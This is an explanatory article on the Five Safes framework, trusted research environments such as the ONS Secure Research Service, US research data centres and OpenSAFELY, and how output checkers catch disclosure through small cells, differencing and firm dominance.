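# The Five Safes, trusted research environments and output checking for confidential data

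## What are trusted research environments and the Five Safes?

A trusted research environment is a controlled facility, either a physical room or a remote computer system, where approved people analyse confidential data. Only checked results leave the facility. "Secure lab", "data enclave" and "secure data environment" mean much the same. Many of these facilities describe their safeguards using the Five Safes, a framework of five questions about projects, people, settings, data and outputs. The framework began in 2003 at the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) and has since spread to statistical agencies, health bodies and statutes in several countries. The ONS's own facility, the Secure Research Service, had 868 current projects in July 2026, according to ONS figures.

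### Why detail is useful and risky

Most of the data in these facilities is microdata, meaning records with one row for each person, household or firm. Researchers can use microdata to answer questions that published tables weren't designed to answer, such as how a serious illness affects a person's pay. Hospital records show the diagnosis but not whether the patient went back to work, and payroll records show pay but not illness, as ONS points out in its account of a study that linked the two. Answering the question requires records of the same person's diagnosis and pay over several years.

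Such a row can identify someone even without a name, because an age, an occupation, a district and a month of hospital admission may together fit only one person. Desai, Ritchie and Welpton (2016), in *Five Safes*, give the example of a 109-year-old man living in Brussels. They grade data by how much work identification would take. A name and address identify someone at once, a social security number has to be looked up in a list, and a postal code combined with age, gender and occupation requires outside information and some time.

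Statistical offices commonly use "de-identified data" to mean microdata from which the holder has removed names and other direct identifiers, though the people in them may still be recognisable. Some laws are stricter. South Australia's *Public Sector (Data Sharing) Act 2016* counts personal information as de-identified only once it no longer concerns anyone who is "reasonably identifiable". Calling a dataset de-identified therefore tells people little unless they know which meaning is intended.

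### Three ways to share the same records

A data holder can publish a file with most of the detail removed, license a more detailed file for download, or keep the data in a facility and let researchers use them there. ONS did all three with the 2021 census of England and Wales.

Anyone can download the public file, a teaching sample of 604,351 people, or 1% of the population. It has 19 variables in broad categories, and the most detailed location it gives is a region, or Inner or Outer London. ONS does not control who downloads the file or why, so nearly all the protection has to come from the data itself.

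The two licensed files on individuals each cover 5% of people, about three million. Users register with the UK Data Service, a national data archive, accept a licence, and then keep the file on their own computers. One version identifies areas only down to the region but has finer categories for other variables. The other identifies groups of local authorities, or single authorities of at least 120,000 people, but has coarser categories. A separate licensed file on whole households carries more risk, because the characteristics of several people together are more distinctive than those of one. ONS left out households of more than eight people and replaced each person's ethnic group with an indicator of whether all members of the household share the same one.

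The fullest sample stays inside a facility, where only accredited researchers on accredited projects can use it. It covers 10% of people, has 189 variables and identifies individual local authorities. Even this sample is slightly altered, because ONS swaps a small number of records in the census data before drawing any of the samples.

An output is anything a researcher asks to take out of a trusted research environment, such as a table, coefficient, graph, program, page of notes or trained model. Output checking is the review of each output for disclosure risk before release. It draws on statistical disclosure control (US agencies say "disclosure avoidance"), the methods used to stop statistics from revealing facts about a person or firm. These methods include merging categories before researchers see the data and examining finished tables.

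### The five questions, and one study taken through them

In slightly simplified wording, the questions that Desai and his co-authors set out in 2016 are these:

- **Safe projects:** is this an appropriate use of the data?
- **Safe people:** can the data holder trust the researchers to use the data properly?
- **Safe settings:** does the facility limit unauthorised use?
- **Safe data:** is there a disclosure risk in the data themselves?
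- **Safe outputs:** are the results free of anything that would expose an individual?

Ritchie (2017), in *The 'Five Safes'*, groups projects, people and settings as managerial controls, and data and outputs as statistical controls. Bailie and Gong (2025), in *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, distinguish two flows of information. Detailed data go from the statistical office to a few researchers, and some results later go from the researchers to the public, subject to output checking.

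In June 2025 ONS published a study of what happened to people aged 25 to 64 in England after a first hospital diagnosis of a major illness. It linked hospital admissions to monthly payroll tax records, benefit records, death registrations and the census. *Using the power of linked data to understand factors preventing people from working* (Rourke, 2023) described the programme's controls when the work was starting, and those controls cover all five questions.

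The National Statistician's Data Ethics Advisory Committee assessed the project as ethically sound and for the public good. ONS also limited use of the linked data to statistics and research, so officials may not use them to decide a particular person's treatment or benefits. This limit matters because the department that pays the benefits supplied some of the records.

The people were ONS staff with government security vetting and training in data security. Nobody else could enter, including staff of the partner health and benefits departments. This is stricter than usual, since many projects in trusted research environments admit accredited outside academics.

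The data were stored and analysed in a secure virtual environment. Linking records poses a separate problem, because somebody has to match one agency's identifiers with another's. ONS handles this by separating the data so that analysts never see names and addresses alongside health conditions or financial records.

Names, addresses and NHS numbers were removed before ONS combined the data. The combined data still included monthly pay over nearly nine years, hospital diagnoses, age, region and ethnicity. ONS replaced any monthly pay above the 99.9th centile with the value at that centile, which hides the exact pay of the highest earners, whether or not that was the purpose. Even so, someone who knew when a colleague had a stroke and roughly what that colleague earned might well find that colleague's row, so it would be irresponsible to publish the file on a website.

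ONS released its estimates only after disclosure control. Over the five years after a stroke, people lost an average of £18,785 in earnings, in 2023 prices, and in the fourth year their probability of being in paid work was 12.1 percentage points lower than before. Averages over so many patients reveal very little about any one of them. ONS also published breakdowns by age, sex, ethnicity and region, which need more care because each number is based on fewer people.

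ONS (2026) used linked tax and hospital data again to study people with several conditions, and found that those who already had diabetes lost an average of £14,594 over the five years after going into hospital with chronic kidney disease. Sharland (2025) says in *Exploring how personal health affects economic activity* that the wider programme's early findings on weight-loss surgery and talking therapies have already shaped government spending decisions.

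### How control over people buys detail in the data

The central idea of the framework is that the five controls work in combination, so a holder can relax one by tightening others. This is why the wages study would have been impossible with a public file. *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) illustrates the idea with the controls that a holder might put on three versions of one dataset. The table below shows the census samples of individuals in its upper part and the levels from Green and Ritchie in its lower part.

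| | Public file | Licensed download | Research facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people in the 2021 census | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Variables | 19 | 87 or 89 | 189 |
| Smallest area | Region | Region, or grouped local authority | Local authority |
| Control on projects | None | Some (online application) | High (human review) |
| Control on people | None | Some (licence) | High (compulsory training) |
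| Control on settings | None | Some (online guidance) | High (isolated environment) |
| Control on outputs | None | None | High (manual review of all) |
| Control on data | Very high (full anonymisation) | High (e.g. little geography) | Minimal (de-identification only) |

From the left column to the right, control on the data decreases while the other controls increase. *Using the Five Safes*, on the framework's website, explains that data in a trusted research environment, the right-hand column, can be very "unsafe", meaning highly detailed, while the use as a whole is safe. One researcher has compared the arrangement to a graphic equaliser, on which several sliders together produce the sound.

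Desai and colleagues would settle who needs the data, for what and where before asking how much detail to remove. They reason that the other four controls cost money and effort but leave the research intact, whereas detail removed from the data is lost to every later study. Cost can instead favour removing more detail and relying less on the other controls. A public file is expensive to prepare but costs almost nothing for each extra user, while a facility has to keep paying for application reviews, training and output checks. For a classroom, the public file is clearly the better choice. Green and Ritchie add that leaving the data until last is a suggestion, not a rule, since sometimes the level of detail is fixed from the start and the other controls have to fit around it.

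Desai and colleagues recommend answering each of the five questions separately, on the assumption that the others can be resolved. For example, an official deciding whether researchers may use a dataset for epidemiology should assume that a suitable facility can exist, because the technology has no bearing on whether the purpose is right. The five answers are tested together only at the end, and a design can still fail at that stage, for instance because no secure facility is available.

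That last step takes more than adding a score for people to a score for settings, because the two affect each other. Green and Ritchie point out that a user's chance of making a mistake depends partly on the computer system, and that how well the system's controls work depends partly on the user's training.

### From a board paper to legislation

In early 2003 the ONS board received a proposal for a virtual research data centre, where academics could analyse sensitive microdata under controlled conditions. To explain it, the statistician Felix Ritchie divided the problem into four parts: projects, people, settings and outputs. He left out data because the facility was meant for highly detailed records anyway. ONS added data as the fifth part in 2007 or 2008, when it wanted to describe everything it released, including open files. For years the scheme was called the "VML security model", after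 the facility's name, the Virtual Microdata Laboratory. Desai and colleagues trace the name "Five Safes" to a Google search that somebody in New Zealand made in 2013.

Their 2016 working paper was the first detailed description of how to use the framework; earlier papers had mostly used it to frame other subjects. They wrote it partly to correct organisations that had begun to assume a solution must be "safe" in all five respects, in the everyday sense of the word, which would rule out most useful access. Green and Ritchie report that the paper remains the most widely cited account of the framework, and they count 2 academic references to the Five Safes in 2014 and 96 in 2022.

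By then the statistical offices of Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Mexico and Norway were formally describing their research facilities in these terms. In the United States, the data enclave at NORC, a research organisation in Chicago, was an early adopter, taking up the four-part version in 2005. Americans often call the framework the "portfolio approach". The French secure data centre changed little when it adopted the framework, fitting the five headings to its existing arrangements so that foreigners could compare them more easily. Most of this history comes from Ritchie and his co-authors, who have an obvious interest in it, though Bailie and Gong also describe the framework as guiding decisions at the British, Australian and New Zealand statistical offices.

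Legislators also drew on the Five Safes. The South Australian Act of 2016 lists all five by name as "trusted access principles", each with factors that an agency must weigh, such as whether the data are necessary for the purpose and how likely a publication is to help identify someone. The UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 does not use the name, but Ritchie finds purpose, setting, people and output checking in its research provisions, which ONS strongly influenced. Australia's federal Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022 turned the safes into five "data sharing principles".

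The Department of Finance's *Statutory Review of the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022* (2025), by the independent reviewer Stephen King, found that the federal Act had not achieved its objectives. King blamed its complex and prescriptive design and agencies' unlimited discretion to refuse requests. The Act lapses on 1 April 2027 unless Parliament amends it, and in March 2026 the Department of Finance said the government was still considering its response. This suggests that writing the five questions into a statute will not make a reluctant agency share data, though it is not evidence against the questions themselves.

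### No pass mark

The framework does not specify how good an answer has to be. Ritchie states explicitly that it organises decisions without defining how to make them, so it does not determine which research proposals to accept or what level of detail is safe in a given facility. *Building confidence in the handling and use of data* (2018), guidance from the Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK regulator of official statistics, also leaves organisations to use their own judgement on the steps in each area.

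A numerical standard would be hard to write. One popular measure for data is k-anonymity, which requires every combination of chosen characteristics in a file to match at least k records, so that an intruder who finds a match has at most a 1 in k chance of having the right person. Somebody still has to choose k and guess which characteristics an intruder would know. Outputs can have numerical rules too, such as a minimum of ten people or firms in every cell of a table, but Desai and colleagues warn that in some circumstances a cell can be disclosive however many it contains. Projects, people and settings are even harder to measure, and there is no common unit for comparing the worth of a project with the strength of a firewall. Green and Ritchie regard the lack of a numerical standard as a strength because it makes people look for evidence and agree on a judgement, while critics see a box-ticking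 exercise.

Defenders of the Five Safes concede that people can invoke the framework without protecting anyone. One UK government organisation declares itself "Five Safes compliant", which Green and Ritchie call meaningless. They also describe a hypothetical plan that refers to the safes but protects nobody. It skips the ethics review, gives the data to people the planners trust, and keeps all the detail because the planners looked through the data and found no one they knew.

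## How do researchers get access to data they cannot take away?

Researchers who want the US Census Bureau's confidential records usually have to go to a Federal Statistical Research Data Center, a locked computer room, most often on a university campus or inside a Federal Reserve Bank. The Bureau operated 37 of these centres in February 2026, according to its *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*. British researchers can often log in from their own offices instead. Under a third arrangement, OpenSAFELY, researchers never see the records and instead write code that runs where the records are.

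### A project that helps the Census Bureau

Suppose an economist wants to know where imported goods go after they reach an American port. The model timetable in the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026) is for a five-year project of this kind, which links import records to a freight survey and to files on individual businesses. The work requires details of particular shipments and firms that the Bureau is not allowed to publish.

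The economist first talks to the administrator of a nearby centre, who will probably ask for an overview of two or three pages. The centre's director also has to agree to host the project, and there may be a fee. The economist then submits a formal application through an online portal shared by 16 federal statistical agencies and units. The application explains why public data would not be enough, sets out the equations to be estimated and describes the results the project should produce. Reviewers want that description before anyone opens the data, because an estimate for one industry in one county may rest on very few firms.

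A project must have a statistical purpose, meaning that it describes groups rather than particular people or businesses. The Bureau prohibits commercial, regulatory and enforcement uses, so a regulator could not use a centre to investigate a company. The Bureau also expects proposals not to make specific policy recommendations.

The project must also benefit the Bureau itself. Federal law lets only sworn staff examine individual census records, but the Bureau can swear in temporary staff to help with its work, and outside researchers gain access this way. Their proposals must therefore show that the research's main purpose is likely to benefit Census Bureau programmes in at least one of thirteen listed ways. These include checking the quality of a little-used variable and comparing the Bureau's figures with an independent source. The economist could offer a technical report on how far the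 data overstate imports at ports.

Business records usually contain federal tax information, so the economist needs to show at least two benefits instead of one, and the Internal Revenue Service also reviews the request. The benefit test comes from census law, not from the use of secure rooms. The Michigan RDC's *Benefits to the U.S. Census Bureau* explains that researchers who want only other agencies' data don't have to write a benefit statement. A study that uses census data could fail the test if it doesn't benefit the Census Bureau, even if it is valuable to everybody else.

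At least two subject experts read each proposal, and other staff check policy, disclosure risk and whether the data are available. The Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*, revised in June 2026, limits the Bureau's own review to twelve weeks. Other agencies whose data the project uses may need longer.

### Fingerprints and an oath for life

Once the Bureau has approved the project, the economist can apply for Special Sworn Status, the legal standing that allows an outsider to see the records. The first phase involves fingerprints, a notarised document and online training. An online background check then covers past addresses, foreign travel, education, jobs and references. The last phase is an interview. The Bureau does the initial review, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people for the federal government, does the final one.

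Foreign nationals can apply, but every applicant, including US citizens, must have lived in the United States for at least three of the past five years and have the backing of a US institution. If researchers work abroad for three months or more, the Bureau suspends their status, and they have to reapply after returning.

The economist then takes a lifelong oath of confidentiality. The affidavit the Census Bureau has used for its employees begins, "I will not disclose any information contained in the schedules, lists, or statements", and it still applies after they leave. A sworn researcher faces the same legal penalties as an employee.

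The oath is permanent, but researchers have to renew their status every year and repeat their training, including a course on tax records. Even people whose projects use no tax data have to take that course, because they might see some by accident in the centre.

### Working inside the centre

The data are on servers in Bowie, Maryland, not in the building where the economist works. The economist reaches them through a thin client, a computer with no hard drive that displays what is on the server and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. The economist can work with individual records in ordinary statistical software such as Stata, R or Python, but cannot connect to the internet or download files. Bureau staff log and monitor all user activity, and the room has cameras and badge readers, according to the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Researcher Experience and Resources*.

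Researchers also need permission to bring material in. Staff upload any outside data for them, and only a few specialists at the Bureau handle names and Social Security numbers, which never reach the centres. If a project needs to match outside records on named people to census records, those specialists do the matching, which cost at least $25,000 per dataset in the 2024 fiscal year.

The Census Bureau's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) sets strict rules, even on small matters. Researchers may not open the door for a cleaner, a security guard or a colleague who has forgotten a badge, except in an emergency. The handbook bans laptops and memory sticks. It allows phones, but not for calls, messages or browsing, and researchers must download any music beforehand because streaming would use the internet.

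The ban on discussing results that the Bureau hasn't cleared probably changes research habits more than any other rule. It covers general patterns as well as numbers, so the economist can't tell a colleague outside that an effect was positive. Under the FSRDC's *Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024), the ban applies even between two sworn members of the same project once they have left the centre. Inside, teammates at different centres can use a messaging program in the project's workspace. A doctoral student couldn't show a puzzling result to a supervisor without sworn status, which may be one reason the Bureau recommends that supervisors apply too.

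### The American penalties

Section 214 of the U.S. Code's *Title 13—Census* sets the maximum penalty for wrongful disclosure at five years in prison, a fine of $5,000, or both. Yet the Census Bureau warns researchers of a fine of up to $250,000. The likely reason is that a general federal law on fines may supersede the older amount, as the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) explains.

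A separate law protects information that agencies collect under a pledge of confidentiality for exclusively statistical purposes. Under section 3572 of the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*, a sworn person who wilfully discloses such information, knowing that the law prohibits it, commits a felony and faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

The Bureau has its own sanctions for people who release results without permission, even when it would have approved those results. For a first offence, it suspends their access and sends a warning letter, normally copied to their head of department or dean. For a second, it bans them for a year from applying for new projects and writes to the head of their university. For a third, it makes the ban permanent.

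If protected information gets out, the Census Bureau suspends the researcher's status immediately and may refer the case to the Department of Justice. Two or more breaches within twelve months can also close the centre, temporarily or permanently. Other researchers could lose their access because of a colleague's carelessness, which gives them a reason to watch each other.

### The British route

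A researcher at a British university who wants to study how schooling affects later earnings might use the Longitudinal Education Outcomes dataset, which links pupils' school records to their later work and pay. More than 70 projects in the ONS's Secure Research Service were using the dataset, according to *Office for National Statistics (ONS)*, an account of the office's work by ADR UK, a partnership that promotes research on government records.

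The Digital Economy Act 2017 allows public authorities to share de-identified data for research in the public interest, provided that the researcher, project and facility are all accredited. By July 2026 the scheme had accredited more than 6,400 researchers, nearly 1,300 projects and 12 facilities. These figures come from the UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2026), a consultation on changing the criteria.

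For full accreditation, a researcher needs either a degree with a substantial share of mathematics or statistics, at lower second-class honours or above, or at least three years' experience of quantitative research. The researcher then takes a free course on data security, the Five Safes and statistical disclosure control, which ends with an assessment. After that, the researcher accepts a declaration about protecting confidentiality and normally goes on a public register. The steps ONS sets out do not include fingerprinting or an interview. Accreditation lasts five years.

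Someone without the degree or the experience can get provisional accreditation for three years. A fully accredited colleague at the same organisation has to supervise all their projects and accept responsibility if they break the rules.

The project needs its own approval. The British test differs most from the American one here, because the research has to serve the public rather than the agency that holds the data. Under the revised criteria that the UK Statistics Authority put out for consultation, a project could do this by, for example, providing evidence for policy or checking existing research. A study of schooling and pay would easily meet this test, even if it didn't improve any survey. Applicants would also have to show that the data are necessary and proportionate, address the ethical issues, name everyone who will have access and make the outcomes openly available.

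Where the researcher then works depends mainly on who holds the data. ONS runs the Secure Research Service, where 254 projects started in the year to July 2026. The UK Data Service runs SecureLab for its more detailed survey and business data, and is accredited under the Act until 31 March 2030, subject to annual reviews (UK Data Service, 2025).

The Act also makes it a crime to disclose personal information received through this route if the person knows that the Act forbids it or is reckless about whether it does. The penalty is up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. The Authority can withdraw a researcher's accreditation, which would end their access at every facility in the scheme.

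In 2025, ONS closed the single system that had handled applications since 2019 and split the work between two new ones, according to its announcement, *The new systems for project and researcher accreditation now live*. One is for accrediting researchers. The other lets applicants for the Secure Research Service choose datasets with a "shopping basket" and apply for them online. ONS has also stopped taking new external research applications for a newer platform, the Integrated Data Service, and will keep the Secure Research Service running indefinitely, according to ADR UK's *ONS shares an update on the future of the Secure Research Service*.

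The criteria may change. The consultation, which closed on 23 October 2026, proposed accepting two years of applied research experience in place of three years of quantitative work, which would open the scheme to more people. The proposals are stricter about location and would require facilities to limit access to users physically in the UK and to take reasonable steps to detect anyone who hides their location with a virtual private network.

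### Safe rooms and remote access

Researchers can reach the same server from a safe room or through a remote connection. In both cases, they see an image of a desktop running on the server, and the files stay there. The room adds control over what happens around the screen. At home, a researcher could photograph a table or let a relative read it. A security camera and a locked door make that harder, but a researcher could still memorise a number.

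In Britain, many accredited researchers connect from their own office or home, under an agreement between their organisation and the facility. Some data owners require researchers to work in a safe room instead. Universities around the country host SafePods, small prefabricated rooms with controlled entry, a camera and a single workstation, so researchers don't have to travel to the facility.

American agencies treat remote access as an exception. New researchers have to start in a research data centre, and a project qualifies only if all its datasets do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics and the National Center for Health Statistics were among the agencies that did not allow remote access in April 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research*. Researchers who get permission have to designate one workspace at home and undergo a video inspection at least once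 a year. If they move house, they lose access until the Census Bureau approves the new workspace.

The American rules also seem to have tightened. In April 2025 the Census Bureau listed most of its data as eligible for remote access, including data mixed with federal tax information. By June 2026 it was excluding projects with any tax information from remote access. Under the newer rule, the economist studying imports would have to do all five years of work in the centre.

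### OpenSAFELY sends the code to the records

OpenSAFELY is based on the view that most researchers need to compute things from patients' records but don't need to look at them. A team led from the University of Oxford built it in 2020, on behalf of NHS England, to study COVID-19 using patients' general practice records. Those records hold dated diagnoses, prescriptions and test results for tens of millions of people. The first large study used the records of more than 17 million adults to find out who was most likely to die of the disease.

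A researcher first writes a definition of the dataset, such as one row for each adult with asthma, with columns for age, prescriptions and hospital admissions. OpenSAFELY uses the definition to generate dummy data, which are invented rows with the right columns and plausible types of value. The researcher writes the whole analysis on an ordinary computer and tests it on these rows. The tests show whether the program runs, but their results have no medical meaning.

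The researcher then submits the code through a website. Software extracts the real data and runs the analysis inside the secure data centres of the companies that store the GP records. The patient-level files stay in an area that the researcher can't open. Approved members of the project can view the aggregate results, such as tables and graphs, in a separate secure area before they ask to take anything out.

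The platform keeps a public log of the jobs it runs, and researchers have to publish their code, so outsiders can see what analyses a project ran on the records. They can't do this in an ordinary research facility, where the operator may have a full log of a user's activity but the public has to trust the operator to check it.

OpenSAFELY is less convenient for researchers than a conventional facility. Code that works on tidy invented rows may fail on real ones, where the same test result can appear twice or a date of birth can fall after a diagnosis. In a conventional facility a researcher would look at the odd records directly, but on OpenSAFELY they have to write more code to count and summarise the oddities, then wait for it to run. The design suits analyses that people can specify in advance better than open-ended exploration. It also depends on someone having organised the records well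 enough for other people to write code for them without seeing them.

In the platform's first years, researchers could use it only to study COVID-19. In 2025 the government authorised a pilot that opened it to other analysis.

### How the three compare

| | US research data centre | Secure Research Service or SecureLab | OpenSAFELY |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | Individual records without names | Individual records without names | Dummy data, then aggregate results |
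| What is logged | All user activity, plus entry to the room | Activity inside the facility | Every job, in a public log |
| Who may apply | Residents of the US for three of the past five years, with a US institution | People with a suitable degree or experience, or a supervisor who has accreditation | Researchers whose project NHS England approves |
| Waiting time | Up to 12 weeks for the Bureau's review, then at least 3 to 4 months for sworn status | About 3 to 5 weeks to accredit a person, plus project approval | Depends on project approval |
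| Main sanctions | Up to 5 years in prison, fines, lifetime ban | Up to 2 years in prison, fines, loss of accreditation | Loss of access, fines under data protection law |

The American wait is long because the steps come one after another. If the Bureau takes its full twelve weeks, the economist should expect six or seven months between applying and starting work, not counting drafting time. The Congressional Research Service says approval through the shared portal is expected to take 12 to 24 weeks, and longer where state or local governments also have to agree. The British figure, from *Researcher approvals and training*, a guide for researchers in Scotland, covers only the researcher's accreditation. A researcher who is already accredited can skip that step for the next project, whereas an American researcher with current sworn status has to pass the benefit test again.

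The heavier American sanctions don't show that American data are safer. The threat of prison deters only people who expect to be caught, and a court can do little about a person who has left the country, which may be part of the reason for the residence rules. Penalties also do little to prevent honest mistakes. OpenSAFELY relies least on punishment because its users have much less to leak. They never see patient records, which a careless user of a conventional facility could describe to a friend.

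## How can a published statistic reveal a person or a firm?

An ordinary average, count or graph can reveal what one person earns or what one firm sells. Often a reader can work out the figure using only subtraction and some knowledge of who is in the data. Output checkers have a test for each of the common ways this can happen. Most of the tests apply to a cell, the group of people or firms behind a single number.

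Researchers in the American research data centres follow the FSRDC's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023), a handbook with worked examples. Version 4.0, from September 2023, appears to be the latest public version, and in February 2026 the Census Bureau still referred researchers to the handbook for the detailed rules. Ritchie (2023) covers the same problems for Britain in *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* and is less strict about several of them.

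### Small cells

If a table gives the average income of dentists in a village with only one dentist, it reveals that dentist's income. If there are two, each can use their own income to work out the other's. For example, if the average is $120,000 and one dentist earns $100,000, the other must earn $140,000. With three dentists, each can work out only the combined income of the other two, unless two of them share their figures to work out the third's.

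The Census Bureau requires at least three people, households or firms in every cell. Ritchie calls three the only threshold with a clear statistical justification, but most organisations use five or ten. A higher threshold leaves a margin for error and makes it harder to isolate someone by comparing two tables.

For data that include federal tax information, the Bureau applies higher limits, based on the tax authority's requirements, as the area gets smaller:

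| Area the estimate describes | Minimum number of companies or housing units |
|---|---|
| Whole country | 3 |
| State | 10 |
| Part of a state | 20 |
| ZIP code | 100 |

A group of states counts as national if the researcher doesn't break the results down by state. The limits are higher for smaller areas because fewer people there could match a statistic, and the neighbours may know all of them.

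Members of a cell must also be independent of each other. Five people may belong to one family, and four doctors' surgeries may belong to one organisation that knows all their figures. For business data, the American centres count firms rather than shops or factories, so a chain with 30 shops counts once.

The two handbooks disagree about empty cells. FSRDC treats a count of zero as harmless because the cell contains nobody to learn about. Ritchie points out that an empty cell can still reveal something about everyone outside it, which he calls class disclosure. If nobody in a village earns more than £45,000, readers learn a limit on every resident's pay, however many residents there are. Class disclosure matters only when the zero is informative, and many aren't, such as a count of zero for patients over 80 with a living parent.

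The Census Bureau considers it a disclosure to reveal that a person or firm is in a dataset, since with tax records this shows that they filed a return. The Bureau also tries to avoid output that only looks like a disclosure, because people who think their answers have leaked may refuse the next survey. A count of one in a table can look like a disclosure even if every reader who claims to recognise the person is wrong.

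Hiding a small number is harder than it looks. Ritchie uses an invented table of former students, here with the salaries left out:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 212 | 104 | 316 |
| College | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Vocational school | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Total | 251 | 116 | 367 |

With a threshold of ten, the 8 and the 4 are too small to publish. If the researcher blanks only those two, a reader can subtract 21 from 29 and recover the 8. The researcher could remove the affected totals, or also blank the men's figures in the same two rows, even though those are large enough to publish. Statisticians call the second remedy complementary suppression, and it quickly gets complicated in a large table.

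It is usually better to merge college and vocational school into one row, with 39 men and 12 women, and both handbooks prefer this. Ritchie argues that researchers who rethink their categories tend to use the new ones in every later table, which leaves fewer mismatched tables to compare.

### Differencing

Differencing means subtracting one released statistic from another to learn about the few records by which they differ. Suppose a researcher reports that 1,270 people have an average income of $40,000. The researcher then drops two of them and reports an average of $39,900 for the remaining 1,268. Multiplying each average by its count gives the total income of each group:

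- 1,270 × $40,000 = $50,800,000
- 1,268 × $39,900 = $50,593,200

The difference, $206,800, is the combined income of the two missing people. Either of them could subtract their own income and learn the other's exactly. Both averages cover more than a thousand people, so a checker who looked at each alone would pass it.

Dropping a single outlier is worse, because publishing the average with and without it can reveal its exact value. In Ritchie's example, 16 villagers earn an average of £49,125, and the average falls to £32,400 when the researcher leaves out the highest earner. Subtracting the total for 15 villagers from the total for 16 shows that this person earns £300,000.

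The two missing people are an implicit sample, a group that a reader can work out by subtracting one released sample from another. FSRDC requires researchers to find every implicit sample and apply the same tests to it as to the samples they chose. This one is below the minimum of three people, so the second average can't be released.

Rounding adds another layer of protection. Researchers have to round the number of records they report as follows:

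| True count | What the researcher may publish |
|---|---|
| Under 15 | "N < 15" |
| 15 to 99 | Nearest 10 |
| 100 to 999 | Nearest 50 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | Nearest 100 |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | Nearest 500 |
| 100,000 to 999,999 | Nearest 1,000 |
| 1 million or more | Four significant digits |

Under this rule, 1,270 and 1,268 both become 1,300. A reader can see that the average fell by $100 but not how many people dropped out. If one person did, that person earned about $170,000, but if fifty did, they averaged about $42,500, which is unremarkable.

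This protection disappears if the paper mentions that the researcher "removed two outliers". The reader then knows the gap and can place the pair's combined income between about $205,000 and $215,000, even with the rounded count. Averages also have to be rounded, to four significant digits, but in this example that shifts the answer by at most about $13,000 in either direction. Rounding can't replace the test on the implicit sample, and researchers have to give reviewers the exact counts needed to carry out that test.

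A precise percentage can also reveal the exact count behind a rounded one. If 2.94% of 10,200 people come from Northern Ireland, there must be 300 of them, while a reader given "3%" would estimate 306. FSRDC therefore limits the digits in a percentage according to the size of the group. For groups of 15 to 100 people, researchers who calculate a proportion from exact counts may report only one significant digit.

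Implicit samples are easy to miss when a researcher divides the data in more than one way. FSRDC gives the example of 100 firms, of which 48 have employees and 30 are large. From those three figures nobody can tell how many large firms have employees. But if the researcher also reports that 27 firms are both large and employers, a reader can fill in the whole table. The released figures are in bold:

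| | Large | Small | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With employees | **27** | 21 | **48** |
| Without employees | 3 | 49 | 52 |
| All firms | **30** | 70 | **100** |

The table now has a cell of three large firms without employees, which just meets the minimum. If the fourth figure had been 28, the cell would have held two firms and fallen below it.

Some implicit samples come from choices that seem to have nothing to do with confidentiality. If a researcher first defines "college" as any time at college and later as a completed degree, the difference between the two samples is the people who started but didn't finish. Statistical software also drops records with missing values, so two versions of a regression may use slightly different sets of people without the researcher noticing. The figures needed for a subtraction may even come from an official table or a paper from several years ago.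 FSRDC advises researchers not to release results until their samples are final, because a small correction after a first release can make the corrected version impossible to publish.

Two samples that overlap, each containing people the other lacks, don't create an implicit sample by themselves. Checking for implicit samples is also usually unnecessary if the researcher runs different analyses on the larger and smaller samples, since subtracting an average from a regression coefficient yields nothing useful.

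It is unclear how often anyone could use differencing against real research, and Ritchie finds very little evidence either way. He thinks the risk lies mainly within a single project, because different researchers clean and select the same data in ways that outsiders struggle to reproduce. That seems plausible for two unrelated papers but is less reassuring when one team publishes a main result and then repeats it with a few outliers removed, which is common in economics.

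### When one firm dominates a total

A cell can contain several firms and still expose one of them. Suppose five firms in an industry have sales of $60, $30, $4, $3 and $3 million, and a researcher wants to publish the total, $100 million. The cell passes the count test because it has more than three firms, but one firm accounts for 60% of the total.

The second-largest firm can estimate the largest firm's sales most closely. It subtracts its own 30 from the total of 100 and knows that the largest firm sells no more than 70, which is about 17% above the true figure. The firm with sales of 4 can only lower the upper limit to 96, which is 60% too high, and an outsider can't lower it below 100. If the second-largest firm can't make a close estimate, no other single firm can make one by the same subtraction.

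The Census Bureau's p% test measures how close it gets. If X is the total, and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the cell passes when

X − x₁ − x₂ ≥ (p/100) · x₁

The left-hand side is what remains after removing the top two firms, and it is also the amount by which the second-largest firm overestimates its rival. In the example this is 100 − 60 − 30 = 10. With an illustrative p of 15, the remainder has to be at least 15% of 60, which is 9, so the cell passes. With a p of 20, it has to be at least 12, so the cell fails. (One sentence in the FSRDC handbook has the comparison the wrong way round, but the formula is right.)

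The Bureau never publishes the real value of p, and it tells researchers only if they need to know. The handbook doesn't explain why, but one good reason is that a firm could use p to estimate a competitor's sales more closely. Suppose the second-largest firm knew that p was 15 and saw that the total had passed. It could then work out that the three small firms together sell at least 15% as much as the largest. The 70 left after subtracting its own sales must be at least 1.15 times the largest firm's sales, so those sales can't exceed 60.9. The second-largest firm's estimate would fall from 70 to 60.9, almost exactly the true figure.

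For data from before 1992, the Bureau uses the (n,k) test, which a cell fails if its largest n firms account for more than k% of the total. The Bureau sets n at two and keeps k secret. In the example, the top two firms have 90% of sales, so the cell would fail if k were 85, although it passed the p% test at 15. The (n,k) test is stricter than the p% test whenever k and p add up to 100.

Having more firms doesn't necessarily help. Ritchie gives an example with 20 contributors, where the largest has £2,301, the second has £624, and the other 18 have £300 between them. That £300 is about 13% of the largest value, so the total would pass at a p of 10. But the top two account for nearly 91% of the total, so it would fail at a k of 90.

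Checkers can't detect dominance from an average alone, so the researcher has to calculate the ratios from the underlying records. If the paper uses the logarithm of sales, the dominance test still uses sales themselves. If it uses productivity, the test has to cover the variables used to calculate it.

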